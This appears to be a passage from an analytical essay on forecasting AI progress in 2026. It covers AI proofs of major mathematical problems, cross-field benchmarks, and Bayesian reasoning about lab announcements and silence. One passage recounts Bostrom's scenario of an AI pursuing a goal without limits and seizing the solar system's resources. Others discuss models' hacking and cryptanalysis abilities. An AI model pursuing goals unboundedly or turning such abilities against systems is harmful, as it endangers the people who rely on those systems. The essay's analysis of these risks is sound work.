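Forecasters also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This was probably the main problem with the survey of AI researchers, who answered before growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up around April 2024. It also contributed to the errors in the MATH forecasts, although the very low starting scores made the trend hard to see. A reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In* pointed out in a comment that people had tried few models and methods on the benchmark by 2021. The score on another new benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7% to 49% within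 a year, so a wider range of forecasts for MATH would have been sensible.

By 2026, misjudging the difficulty of the problems may have mattered more than misjudging the trend. A forecaster who extended the index's trend in January would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's score almost correctly. The same forecaster could still have thought that a Millennium problem was ten years away, because nobody knew what score a model would need to solve one. However, the model that solved Navier–Stokes may have been well above the trend, which would weaken this argument.

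To predict the date of the Navier–Stokes proof, forecasters also had to predict how much a company would spend on it. Without the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort, the problem might have stayed unsolved for months longer, even with an equally capable model available, and forecasts that now look badly wrong would look slightly less so.

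## Whether progress in mathematics predicts progress elsewhere

Forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics by years and sometimes by decades. Whether they should also raise their forecasts for software, law or medicine depends on how closely progress in mathematics tracks progress in those fields. Over several years, mathematical and other abilities have risen together closely, because newer models have been better than older ones at nearly everything. But from one model to the next, a gain in mathematics often comes without a similar gain elsewhere. A model can set a record in mathematics while trailing a rival in software, and even do worse than its own predecessor on some office tasks.

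### Why mathematical skill might carry over

The OpenAI model that found the unit distance proof was general-purpose, so it could also write code or answer questions about chemistry. When OpenAI announced the result, it argued that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant ideas and satisfy expert reviewers would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It called these abilities part of its path towards automated research, and predicted that AI would soon take a serious role in the creative parts of research, above all in AI research.

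The point about coherence is strong. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each right 99% of the time, the whole proof is right only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, that rises to 82%. A model that regularly completes long proofs must therefore make very few errors or catch the ones it makes. Either ability would help with any long task, if it carries over.

OpenAI called the model "general-purpose", meaning only that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. Mathematical problems could still have made up a large part of the training, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how large.

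### Why mathematics might run ahead

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A program can mark a numerical answer or a Lean proof, practice problems are easy to produce, and checking an answer requires no physical experiment. If a check takes one minute, a model can get about 10,000 results, one after another, in the week that a single laboratory experiment might take. Software has some of the same advantages, but code that passes its tests may still be hard for other engineers to maintain, and no program can reliably mark a legal strategy.

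A checker such as Lean also helps after training, because it can pick out a correct proof from many attempts. In most other work, somebody has to read every attempt or risk using a bad one. OpenAI's October release was a major advance, but its success rate on unsolved problems was about 9%. Employers rarely assign such problems, so comparing that rate with performance in ordinary jobs isn't quite fair. But most jobs depend on how a worker usually performs, and the announcements mainly show a model's best work.

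Daniel Litt saw less of a difference between mathematics and other work. In the January interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that models' inability to do tasks that take a person six months was the biggest obstacle both to high-quality mathematical research and to automating anything else. Litt expected models to produce good research mathematics once they could write software on that scale. On this view, a mathematical breakthrough would be evidence that models could do long projects of every kind.

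The Navier–Stokes proof does not fit this view well, because about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. OpenAI ran many agents in parallel for a short time instead of running a long project. That works when people can divide a problem among many agents and recognise a useful partial result, which is easier in mathematics than in most jobs.

Litt also said that models were much weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory than in optimisation, and suspected that OpenAI's own experts had produced a lot of training data for optimisation. Ten months later, AI had solved two major open problems in optimisation, as that explanation would suggest. But it had also transformed number theory, so a field where AI lags today may not still lag next year.

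### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Barry and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026) reports that Astra leads Epoch AI's mathematics index but trails Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on its software index. A forecaster who assumed that Astra's software score would match its mathematics score of 170 would have been six points too high, which is about four months of progress at the overall index's recent pace of nearly 17 points a year.

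Claude models have had the opposite profile. In May, Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude scored higher in software, and lower in mathematics, than their overall scores would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores. If skill in one subject carried over fully to the other, the two companies' models would not have such different profiles. The most likely reason for the difference is what each company trains its models to do.

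Yet it was Claude that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This may be because Alpöge guided it, or because the model used was unreleased and had different strengths. In either case, proving one famous theorem is poor evidence of which company leads in mathematics, and even poorer evidence of which leads in software.

The differences between subjects are small compared with the progress they share. The best overall score rose by 39 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Astra in September 2026, while Astra's scores in mathematics and software are both within four points of its overall score. The trend in mathematics is therefore very useful for forecasting software ability in 2029, though it is little help in choosing between two current models for a software project. The mathematics and software indices are both built from benchmarks, however, so we can infer little from their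 agreement about work that is hard to mark.

Gaps of two or three points may also not last. Epoch AI explains that it fits the index to all the data together, so new results can change an old model's score. It gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164 in mid-September and 166 by late October. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method on 4 November, so the September scores are not directly comparable with those published since.

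### Astra on a broader index

At launch, Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad general index, so at first it seemed a clear case of mathematics advancing alone. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests behind that index, which include banking tasks, scientific programming and questions about long documents. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeats Artificial Analysis' early verdict of "similar performance" at a higher price.

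That verdict held for less than a week. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol. Astra's score had fallen by eight points since its launch, so the scale had clearly changed. The old tests had probably become too easy to separate Astra from Sol. On the new version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%.

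The detailed results were mixed. Artificial Analysis compares some models' work using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on simulated projects lasting several weeks, which by the usual formula means that judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On tasks drawn from 44 occupations, it scored about 45 points lower, which corresponds to about 44%. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 turns per occupational task, compared with Sol's 45. Customers would get worse work whatever the cause, but Astra may have put in less effort rather than lacked the ability.

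Even in software, Astra's ranking depended on who tested it. When OpenAI launched the model, it called Astra state of the art in software engineering. Artificial Analysis rated it equal to Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, while Epoch AI scored it three points below Fable 5.1.

### From physics to freelance work

Skill in mathematics carries over to theoretical physics, as one would expect from how close the two fields are. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. But these problems have the same advantages as mathematical ones,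 since they are well defined and don't require new observations or experiments.

Anthropic also says that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This is more interesting evidence of broad ability, because a device can fail for reasons that don't appear in a calculation. But the claim comes from a launch announcement, and readers don't know how many designs failed.

AI does much worse on ordinary paid work than on mathematics. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, including chip design,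 finance and law.

| Test | Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | Research-level mathematics with a known answer | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| TheoPhysEval | Calculations in theoretical physics | 98% | GPT-6 Astra |
| GDPx | Professional tasks in 11 fields | 19.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |

These percentages don't measure how far AI has progressed in each field, because the makers of each test chose how hard to make it. Kan and colleagues made GDPx difficult so that it would distinguish between future models. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The freelance result dates from July, before several stronger models came out.

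Scores on work benchmarks are rising quickly too. When the index was new, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The record on GDPx rose from 12% to 19.3% during November. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from mostly unsolved to fully solved in eleven months. Scores on freelance work could rise as quickly, but developers have no equivalent of Lean for training models on it, so a forecaster should allow for a much slower rise.

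GDPx also supports Epoch AI's finding about uneven abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

#### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored six models by the organisation's standards for staff on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, including the two newest, which led Epoch AI's general index.

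One failure shows why skill at proofs may not be enough for experimental research. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A mathematician using a false lemma eventually runs into a contradiction or a failed Lean check, but nothing in Astra's experiment would have exposed the mistake unless Astra had the judgement to suspect its own set-up.

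The models were better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, Fable 5.1 still drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean one.

An editor would have sent back every piece, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the work. But Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. If an organisation removes the tasks that models can do, no model will ever meet the standard on those that remain. The result is good evidence that AI couldn't replace these employees in November, but it understates how much of their work AI had already taken over.

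Mollick (2026) reached a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using the model before its launch. Mollick considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but with important gaps that are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

Everyday practice has lagged behind the famous results even within mathematics. In January, Litt doubted that AI tools had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. Epoch AI found that by August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The true figures may be higher, since authors don't have to disclose their use of AI.

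### Research on AI itself

If mathematical ability made AI much better at AI research, progress could speed up in every field at once. This is the most important way a theorem could affect forecasts of general capability.

Research needs judgement about what to try, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, choosing the experiments and drawing the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

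The *TasteVal* result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is good only at proofs. It also seems to conflict with Astra's botched experiment at Epoch AI, but a system can be excellent at choosing experiments and still need someone to notice when one goes wrong. In *TasteVal*, a separate agent handled the practical work, whereas Astra made a practical mistake and then misinterpreted it. The two tests also used different models.

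Better choices don't automatically speed up progress, because researchers still have to wait for computing power and long training runs. Google DeepMind had a model that reached Olympiad gold in July 2025, but *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that over a year later the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, except that one model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

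Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Kan and colleagues also think the company's models began improving faster in the autumn, though they don't establish why.

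Both statements could be true. AI may do a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Or its help may have started to matter only after the period the October finding covered. The October finding rests on measurements and went against the company's interest in seeming to be ahead, so it deserves more weight. A forecaster could check whether the company's next measurements show a change.

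### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

The Riemann hypothesis had special significance in discussions of AI risk long before November. Williams traces this partly to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an AI that has to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. After the real proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium at that level isn't ready for a bomb, but most of the enrichment work is already done.

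The danger in Bostrom's story comes from an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal without limits. The hypothesis is only an example of a very hard goal, so the story gives no reason to treat a proof of it as a warning. Nothing like the story happened when Alpöge and Claude found a proof.

Yudkowsky's argument is better because people had named the hypothesis as a warning sign in advance. They chose it because they thought solving it would take a kind of thinking that AI didn't have. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied such an idea, that would be important evidence of creativity. So far, outsiders can't tell whether the main ideas were Claude's or Alpöge's.

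A rival proof could weaken the argument further. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it is correct, one person could solve the problem in 2026, and an AI that solved it with an expert's help need not be far beyond human ability.

The proof surprised people. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. But this surprise is primarily a reason to revise forecasts about mathematics. Part of the error was probably in misjudging how hard the hypothesis was to prove, which is not evidence about AI's other abilities.

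Williams says the ability needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The results on freelance and office work fit this fairly well.

If progress in mathematics did not carry over to tasks such as planning a wedding, that would be only partly reassuring, because some dangerous abilities are more like mathematics. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a model can practise hacking easily and get a clear result each time. OpenAI's launch announcement reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A jump in mathematical ability should therefore raise forecasts of hacking ability more than forecasts of how well AI will do most office jobs.

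Forecasters can judge hacking ability directly from tests and incidents, rather than inferring it from theorems a model has proved. In April, seven months before the Riemann proof, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to exploit software flaws.

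## How to update a forecast on an announcement

A forecaster can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to work out how much an announcement should change a forecast. The odds on a hypothesis after the announcement equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the announcement if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has a strong new model and an 80% chance that it has a weak one, so the odds on the strong model are 1 to 4. If the laboratory then makes an announcement that is ten times as probable with the strong model as with the weak one, the odds become 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%.

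*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the same rule to define good news. News about a product is good if it is more probable when the product's quality is higher, and neutral if it is equally probable at every quality. If a company would make the same announcement regardless of what its model could do, the announcement is neutral in this sense.

### The announcement is the evidence

A forecaster's evidence is the announcement of a result rather than the result itself. An announcement requires the laboratory to try the problem, the model to solve it, and the laboratory to decide to publish, so the likelihood ratio has to account for all three steps.

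Suppose a strong model would solve a certain problem half the time and a weak one 5% of the time. If the laboratory named the problem in advance and promised to report the outcome either way, a solution would be 10 times as likely with the strong model as with the weak one. But if it privately tried 40 such problems and publicised any it solved, it would have something to announce 87% of the time even with the weak model. An announcement would then be only about 1.1 times as likely with the strong model, even though the published proof might be the same.

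False claims are probably a smaller problem than selection. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs of the same models. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but by less than three points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These models had been released, though, so the developers knew that anyone could repeat the test.

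Selective reporting also matters less when a forecaster wants to know whether a model can do something at all than when they want to know how often it succeeds. Epoch AI describes the unit distance result and others like it as "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. A single correct proof is enough to show this, however many failures the laboratory left out.

### The missing denominator

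Tao complains that companies announce successes and not failures. If a laboratory announces that its model has solved ten open problems, a forecaster needs to know how many it tried to tell whether the model solves 10% of such problems or only 1%.

If the model solves each of n problems independently with probability p, the chance that it solves exactly k of them is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k problems it solves. The laboratory may have solved more problems than it published, so the forecaster needs the chance of at least ten successes, which is the sum of this expression for k from 10 to n.

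With 100 problems, the 10% model solves ten or more 55% of the time. For the 1% model, the chance of exactly ten is 1.73 × 10^13 × 0.01^10 × 0.99^90, which is 7.0 × 10^−8. The chance of eleven or more adds about 0.6 × 10^−8, for a total of about 1 in 13 million. Dividing 55% by that total gives a likelihood ratio of about 7 million to 1.

| Problems tried | Chance of at least ten, 10% model | Chance of at least ten, 1% model | Likelihood ratio |
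|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 0.0000076% | 7 million to 1 |
| 200 | 99.6% | 0.004% | 25,000 to 1 |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 3.1% | 32 to 1 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 54% | 1.8 to 1 |

With 1,000 problems, the weaker model solves ten on average, so the announcement is weak evidence about which model the laboratory has. A forecaster who initially gave the stronger model a 20% chance would move to 32%, or to 89% if there were only 500 problems.

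When the number of problems tried is unknown, the forecaster has to average the probabilities, not the ratios. Suppose the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the laboratory tried 100 problems and a 10% chance that it tried 1,000. The announcement then has a probability of 59% with the stronger model and 5.4% with the weaker one. That ratio is 11 to 1, compared with 7 million to 1 when the forecaster is certain that the laboratory tried 100.

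The wording of the announcement matters too. If the laboratory said that its model had solved only ten of 1,000 problems, that would be overwhelming evidence for the weaker model, because the stronger one would have solved about 100. If the laboratory instead kept trying problems until it had ten solutions, those solutions would favour neither model, because both would eventually reach ten. The models would differ only in how many problems they needed, about 100 for the stronger and 1,000 for the weaker.

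Real problems aren't independent, either. If one new idea solves five of the ten, the laboratory has closer to six successes than ten.

#### When one problem is enough

A solution to one sufficiently hard problem can be strong evidence by itself. Suppose the weaker model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving any famous problem of a certain kind, and the stronger one had a 10% chance. If the laboratory secretly tried 100 of them, the weaker model would solve at least one only about 1% of the time, while the stronger one almost certainly would. A report of a single solution would therefore favour the stronger model by about 100 to 1, even though the laboratory could have hidden up to 99 failures. There are also few very famous problems, which limits how many a laboratory could have tried. Only six Millennium Prize problems were open, for example, though a laboratory could try the same one many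 times.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the weak point in this argument. Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it, and public models quickly reproduced the proof about non-sofic groups. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the weaker model could easily have solved a problem, a solution can't multiply the odds in favor of a stronger model by more than about 10.

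### Results ahead of the public trend

Announcements are about internal models, but forecasters mostly base their trends on public ones. Suppose public capability rises by 15 index points a year, or 1.25 a month, and internal models are always four months ahead. The best internal model is then always five points above the best public one. An announced model with that lead is on trend, so the forecaster should leave the growth rate at 15 points a year.

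A common mistake is to add the announced score to a chart of public scores. Suppose the best public model scored 100 a year ago and 115 today, and the laboratory announces an internal model at 120. A line from 100 to 120 gives a rate of 20 points a year, which is a third too fast. The extra 5 points come from switching from public models to an internal one, not from faster progress.

An announced score ten points above the public best needs another explanation. The laboratory may be eight months ahead instead of four, with capability still rising at 15 points a year. Or its lead may still be four months, with capability now rising at 30 points a year. A mixture is also possible, such as a six-month lead with capability rising at 20 points a year.

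The release date helps to tell these explanations apart. The public should get an equally capable model after about eight months if only the lead has grown, and after about four if only the pace has changed. The forecaster should write down both predictions on the day of the announcement, and later check that the released model is as capable as the announced one. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, but the released version scored much lower on FrontierMath than the announced one.

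Part of a ten-point gap may also be due to the age of the best public model. If that model came out three months ago, nearly four points of the gap have built up since then.

Luck can widen the gap further. Milgrom discusses the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the object's value. Published scores can have the same bias. If a laboratory measures its model on five tests, each with a random error of about three points, and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

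### Counting the same model twice

When a laboratory releases a model it has announced, forecasters already know most of the news. Suppose a forecaster initially gave fast progress a 20% chance, and the announcement favoured fast over slow progress by 10 to 1. If the forecaster then counted the release as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, the combined ratio would be 100 to 1 and the forecast would rise to 96%.

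The ratio for the release should compare its probability under fast progress with its probability under slow progress, given that the announcement had already been made. If a release within a year then had a 90% chance under fast progress and an 80% chance under slow progress, it multiplies the odds of fast progress by only about 1.1. The forecaster should therefore move from 71% after the announcement to 74% after the release.

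A release can still provide new information, because outsiders can then test the model, find out what it costs and discover weaknesses. Epoch AI's low score for the public o3 was informative because it differed from what the announcement had led people to expect.

Several announcements can also come from one model, as the Navier–Stokes proof in September and the hundreds of results in October apparently did. Both help in judging how strong that model was, but together they count as one observation of how quickly models are improving.

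### What silence implies

Forecasters also have to interpret months when a laboratory announces nothing. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does and chooses what to reveal.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled or label it with a minimum, such as "at least six apples", but cannot lie. A seller with seven apples would earn more by writing "at least seven", so buyers conclude that "at least six" means exactly six, and that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number.

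Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses students' grades to show how this happens in stages. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 report theirs, people assume a silent student has about 2.9, the average for everyone else. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by reporting too, which lowers the average among the silent to 2.45. The process continues until people assume a silent student has the lowest possible average, 2.0.

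Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a seller whose customers can detect any withholding. The assumptions are strong: the seller is truthful, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers can check the claims and know that the seller has the information.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. This is a sensible way to read OpenAI's phrase "a selection of ten results". But Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts the salesman has. Milgrom suggests studying the case where that number is uncertain and nobody can verify it, but doesn't explore it. A forecaster faces that case when a laboratory doesn't say how many results it chose from.

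#### When silence is ambiguous

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In Smith's version of Dye's model, a manager may have no information and can't prove having none. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no information.

In the grades example, suppose half the students have no grade average to report and no way to prove that they don't. Students with averages below about 2.83 now stay silent. The expected grade of a silent student is also about 2.83, only a little below the overall average of 3.0, so silence is now slightly bad news rather than the worst possible news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of later models is that full disclosure breaks down if outsiders don't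 know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove a lack of it.

The cost of disclosure can have a similar effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people disclose only news good enough to justify the expense. If every student had grades to report, but reporting them cost the equivalent of half a grade point, students below 3.0 would not report theirs.

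Those with the best news sometimes don't disclose it. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite evidence that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones disclose theirs to stand out from those below them.

#### Applying the theory to laboratories

None of this research is about AI laboratories, so it applies to them only by analogy. Outsiders know that a leading laboratory almost always has a model in training. They don't know how far along it is, whether anyone has tried it on open problems, or what happened if they did. This is close to Dye's model, so a few quiet months should lower a forecast only slightly. Suppose a laboratory with a breakthrough would stay quiet for three months 60% of the time, and a laboratory without one 80% of the time. Three months of silence would then lower a forecaster's probability of a breakthrough from 20% to 16%.

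Silence about a particular detail can be more revealing. OpenAI must have known roughly how many problems it had tried before its August announcement, and it could have added the number in one sentence. Grossman's assumptions nearly hold here, except that outsiders could not have checked the figure. A sceptical reader should therefore assume that the number was large. The rumour of about 500 attempts is consistent with this, and OpenAI later published the equivalent number for October, which shows that it was able to give one.

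### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, provides a good test of these ideas, because laboratories published some of their results and restricted others.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) presents two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targets a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one in which the sender and receiver share a key). Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison, and asked the model for difficult findings rather than "low hanging fruit".

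*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running its code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and seeing whether it recovered the keys. A subtle speed-up such as the one for AES is harder to check, even with a Lean proof. Laboratories have reason to prefer results that outsiders can check, so announcements probably give an incomplete picture of what models can do where checking is slow.

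The laboratories handled their more serious findings differently. On 2 December, three US government bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but did not create an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

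A forecaster who applied Grossman's rule in late November would have wrongly assumed that internal models had found nothing more serious than the published attacks. Dye's model would have led to a better forecast because it treats silence as only weak evidence, but its explanation for the silence doesn't fit this case well. The companies had impressive results and were keeping them private because of the harm they could do.

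A model by Wagenhofer, which Smith summarises, comes closer. In it, a firm may disclose only moderately good news because very good news can provoke someone else into an action that harms the firm. Similarly, Anthropic published attacks that endangered no working system, and both companies kept the dangerous attacks private. The analogy isn't exact, since the people most at risk from a broken cipher are its users, not the company that broke it.

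The joint statement is weak evidence about the speed of progress. It omits dates, so a forecaster can't tell whether the models were ahead of the trend at the time, or whether the public has since gained access to equally capable ones. It also omits methods and costs, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers contributed or how hard the weaknesses were to find. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that more than one model has the ability, but the forecaster doesn't know how similar the discoveries were.

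The companies' actions are more informative than their description. Both are moving their own systems to new cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They probably wouldn't do that much work for a trivial finding. The US National Security Agency also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the same change, although officials were already worried about quantum computers. Together these are good reasons to raise an estimate of what internal models can do in cryptography, but much weaker reasons to raise an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

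### Motives to announce and to withhold

The chance of an announcement depends on what a company wants as well as what its model can do. One motive is to be first, since mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first. A rumour that others had solved prize problems was enough to start OpenAI's September effort. Famous results probably also help companies recruit, because good researchers want to work with the best models.

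Investors are another audience. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies in early September as preparing for potentially record-breaking share offerings. They had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing quickly while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. The need to convince investors encourages the companies to announce impressive mathematics, and the need to reassure governments may make them more cautious about hacking.

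A strong motive to announce makes each announcement less informative about the model, though it doesn't affect whether an announced proof is correct. Suppose a company would normally have an 80% chance of publicising something in a given month if it had an outstanding model and a 20% chance if it had an ordinary one. An announcement would then favour the outstanding model by 4 to 1. If an upcoming share sale raised those chances to 90% and 60%, the ratio would fall to 1.5 to 1.

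Laboratories also have reasons to keep results private. A result may be dangerous or show competitors that a problem is worth attempting. The company may want to save the news for a product launch, or avoid another argument with mathematicians about credit. These motives are fairly weak in pure mathematics, where a theorem about infinite groups, for example, puts nobody at risk. Silence about mathematics is therefore stronger evidence that a laboratory has no result to report than silence about cryptography or hacking is.

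This could change if AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. Buck and Anders expect that even gossip may dry up at that point. A forecaster who still took silence as a sign of slow progress would then underestimate capabilities most when they were rising fastest.

### Questions to ask of an announcement

A forecaster can usefully ask the following questions in this order. The answers are for the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August.

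1. Is the result correct? Yes. The model wrote a Lean proof of each result, so a forecaster can spend the remaining effort on what the proofs imply.

2. What is the forecast about? The ten results settle whether AI can solve open problems of this kind. The remaining questions matter for forecasts of how often it succeeds, how fast it is improving and what customers will get.

3. How many problems did the laboratory try? OpenAI didn't publish the number. A forecaster might think that 500 is the most likely figure, with a probability of 50%, and give 200 and 1,000 a probability of 25% each. The ten results then favour a 10% model over a 1% model by between 6 and 7 to 1, which would move a forecaster from 20% to 62%.

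4. Could a weaker model have done it? For non-sofic groups, probably. The users who repeated that proof with public models already knew that one was possible, so this weakens the evidence without removing it.

5. How much computation and human help did the model have? OpenAI's estimate of $2,000 for the tokens rules out an enormous budget for the successful attempts. The cost of the failures and the amount of human help are unknown.

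6. Was the model ahead of the trend? Outsiders couldn't tell on 1 August, but the released Astra's index score later matched the public trend for that day. A model four months ahead of that trend would have scored five or six points more. The August results therefore give no reason to raise the growth rate.

7. When did the public get the model? After 34 days. A much longer wait would have suggested that OpenAI's internal lead was growing.

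8. Has the forecast already counted this model? Astra's release in September and its benchmark scores concern the same model as the August results. A forecaster should combine them to judge how capable Astra is, and count Astra once when estimating the pace of progress.

9. Has anyone tested the model on problems that the laboratory did not choose? Yes. Adamczewski and Bloom found that a pre-release Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős conjectures within a fixed budget. If those conjectures were as hard as the problems OpenAI tried, that result would favour the 1% model by about 5 to 1 and bring the forecaster from 62% back down to 23%. The change should probably be smaller, because the Erdős test was unusually demanding. A success rate of around 3% fits both the August results and the Erdős test better than either 1% or 10%, as long as OpenAI really did try about 500 problems.
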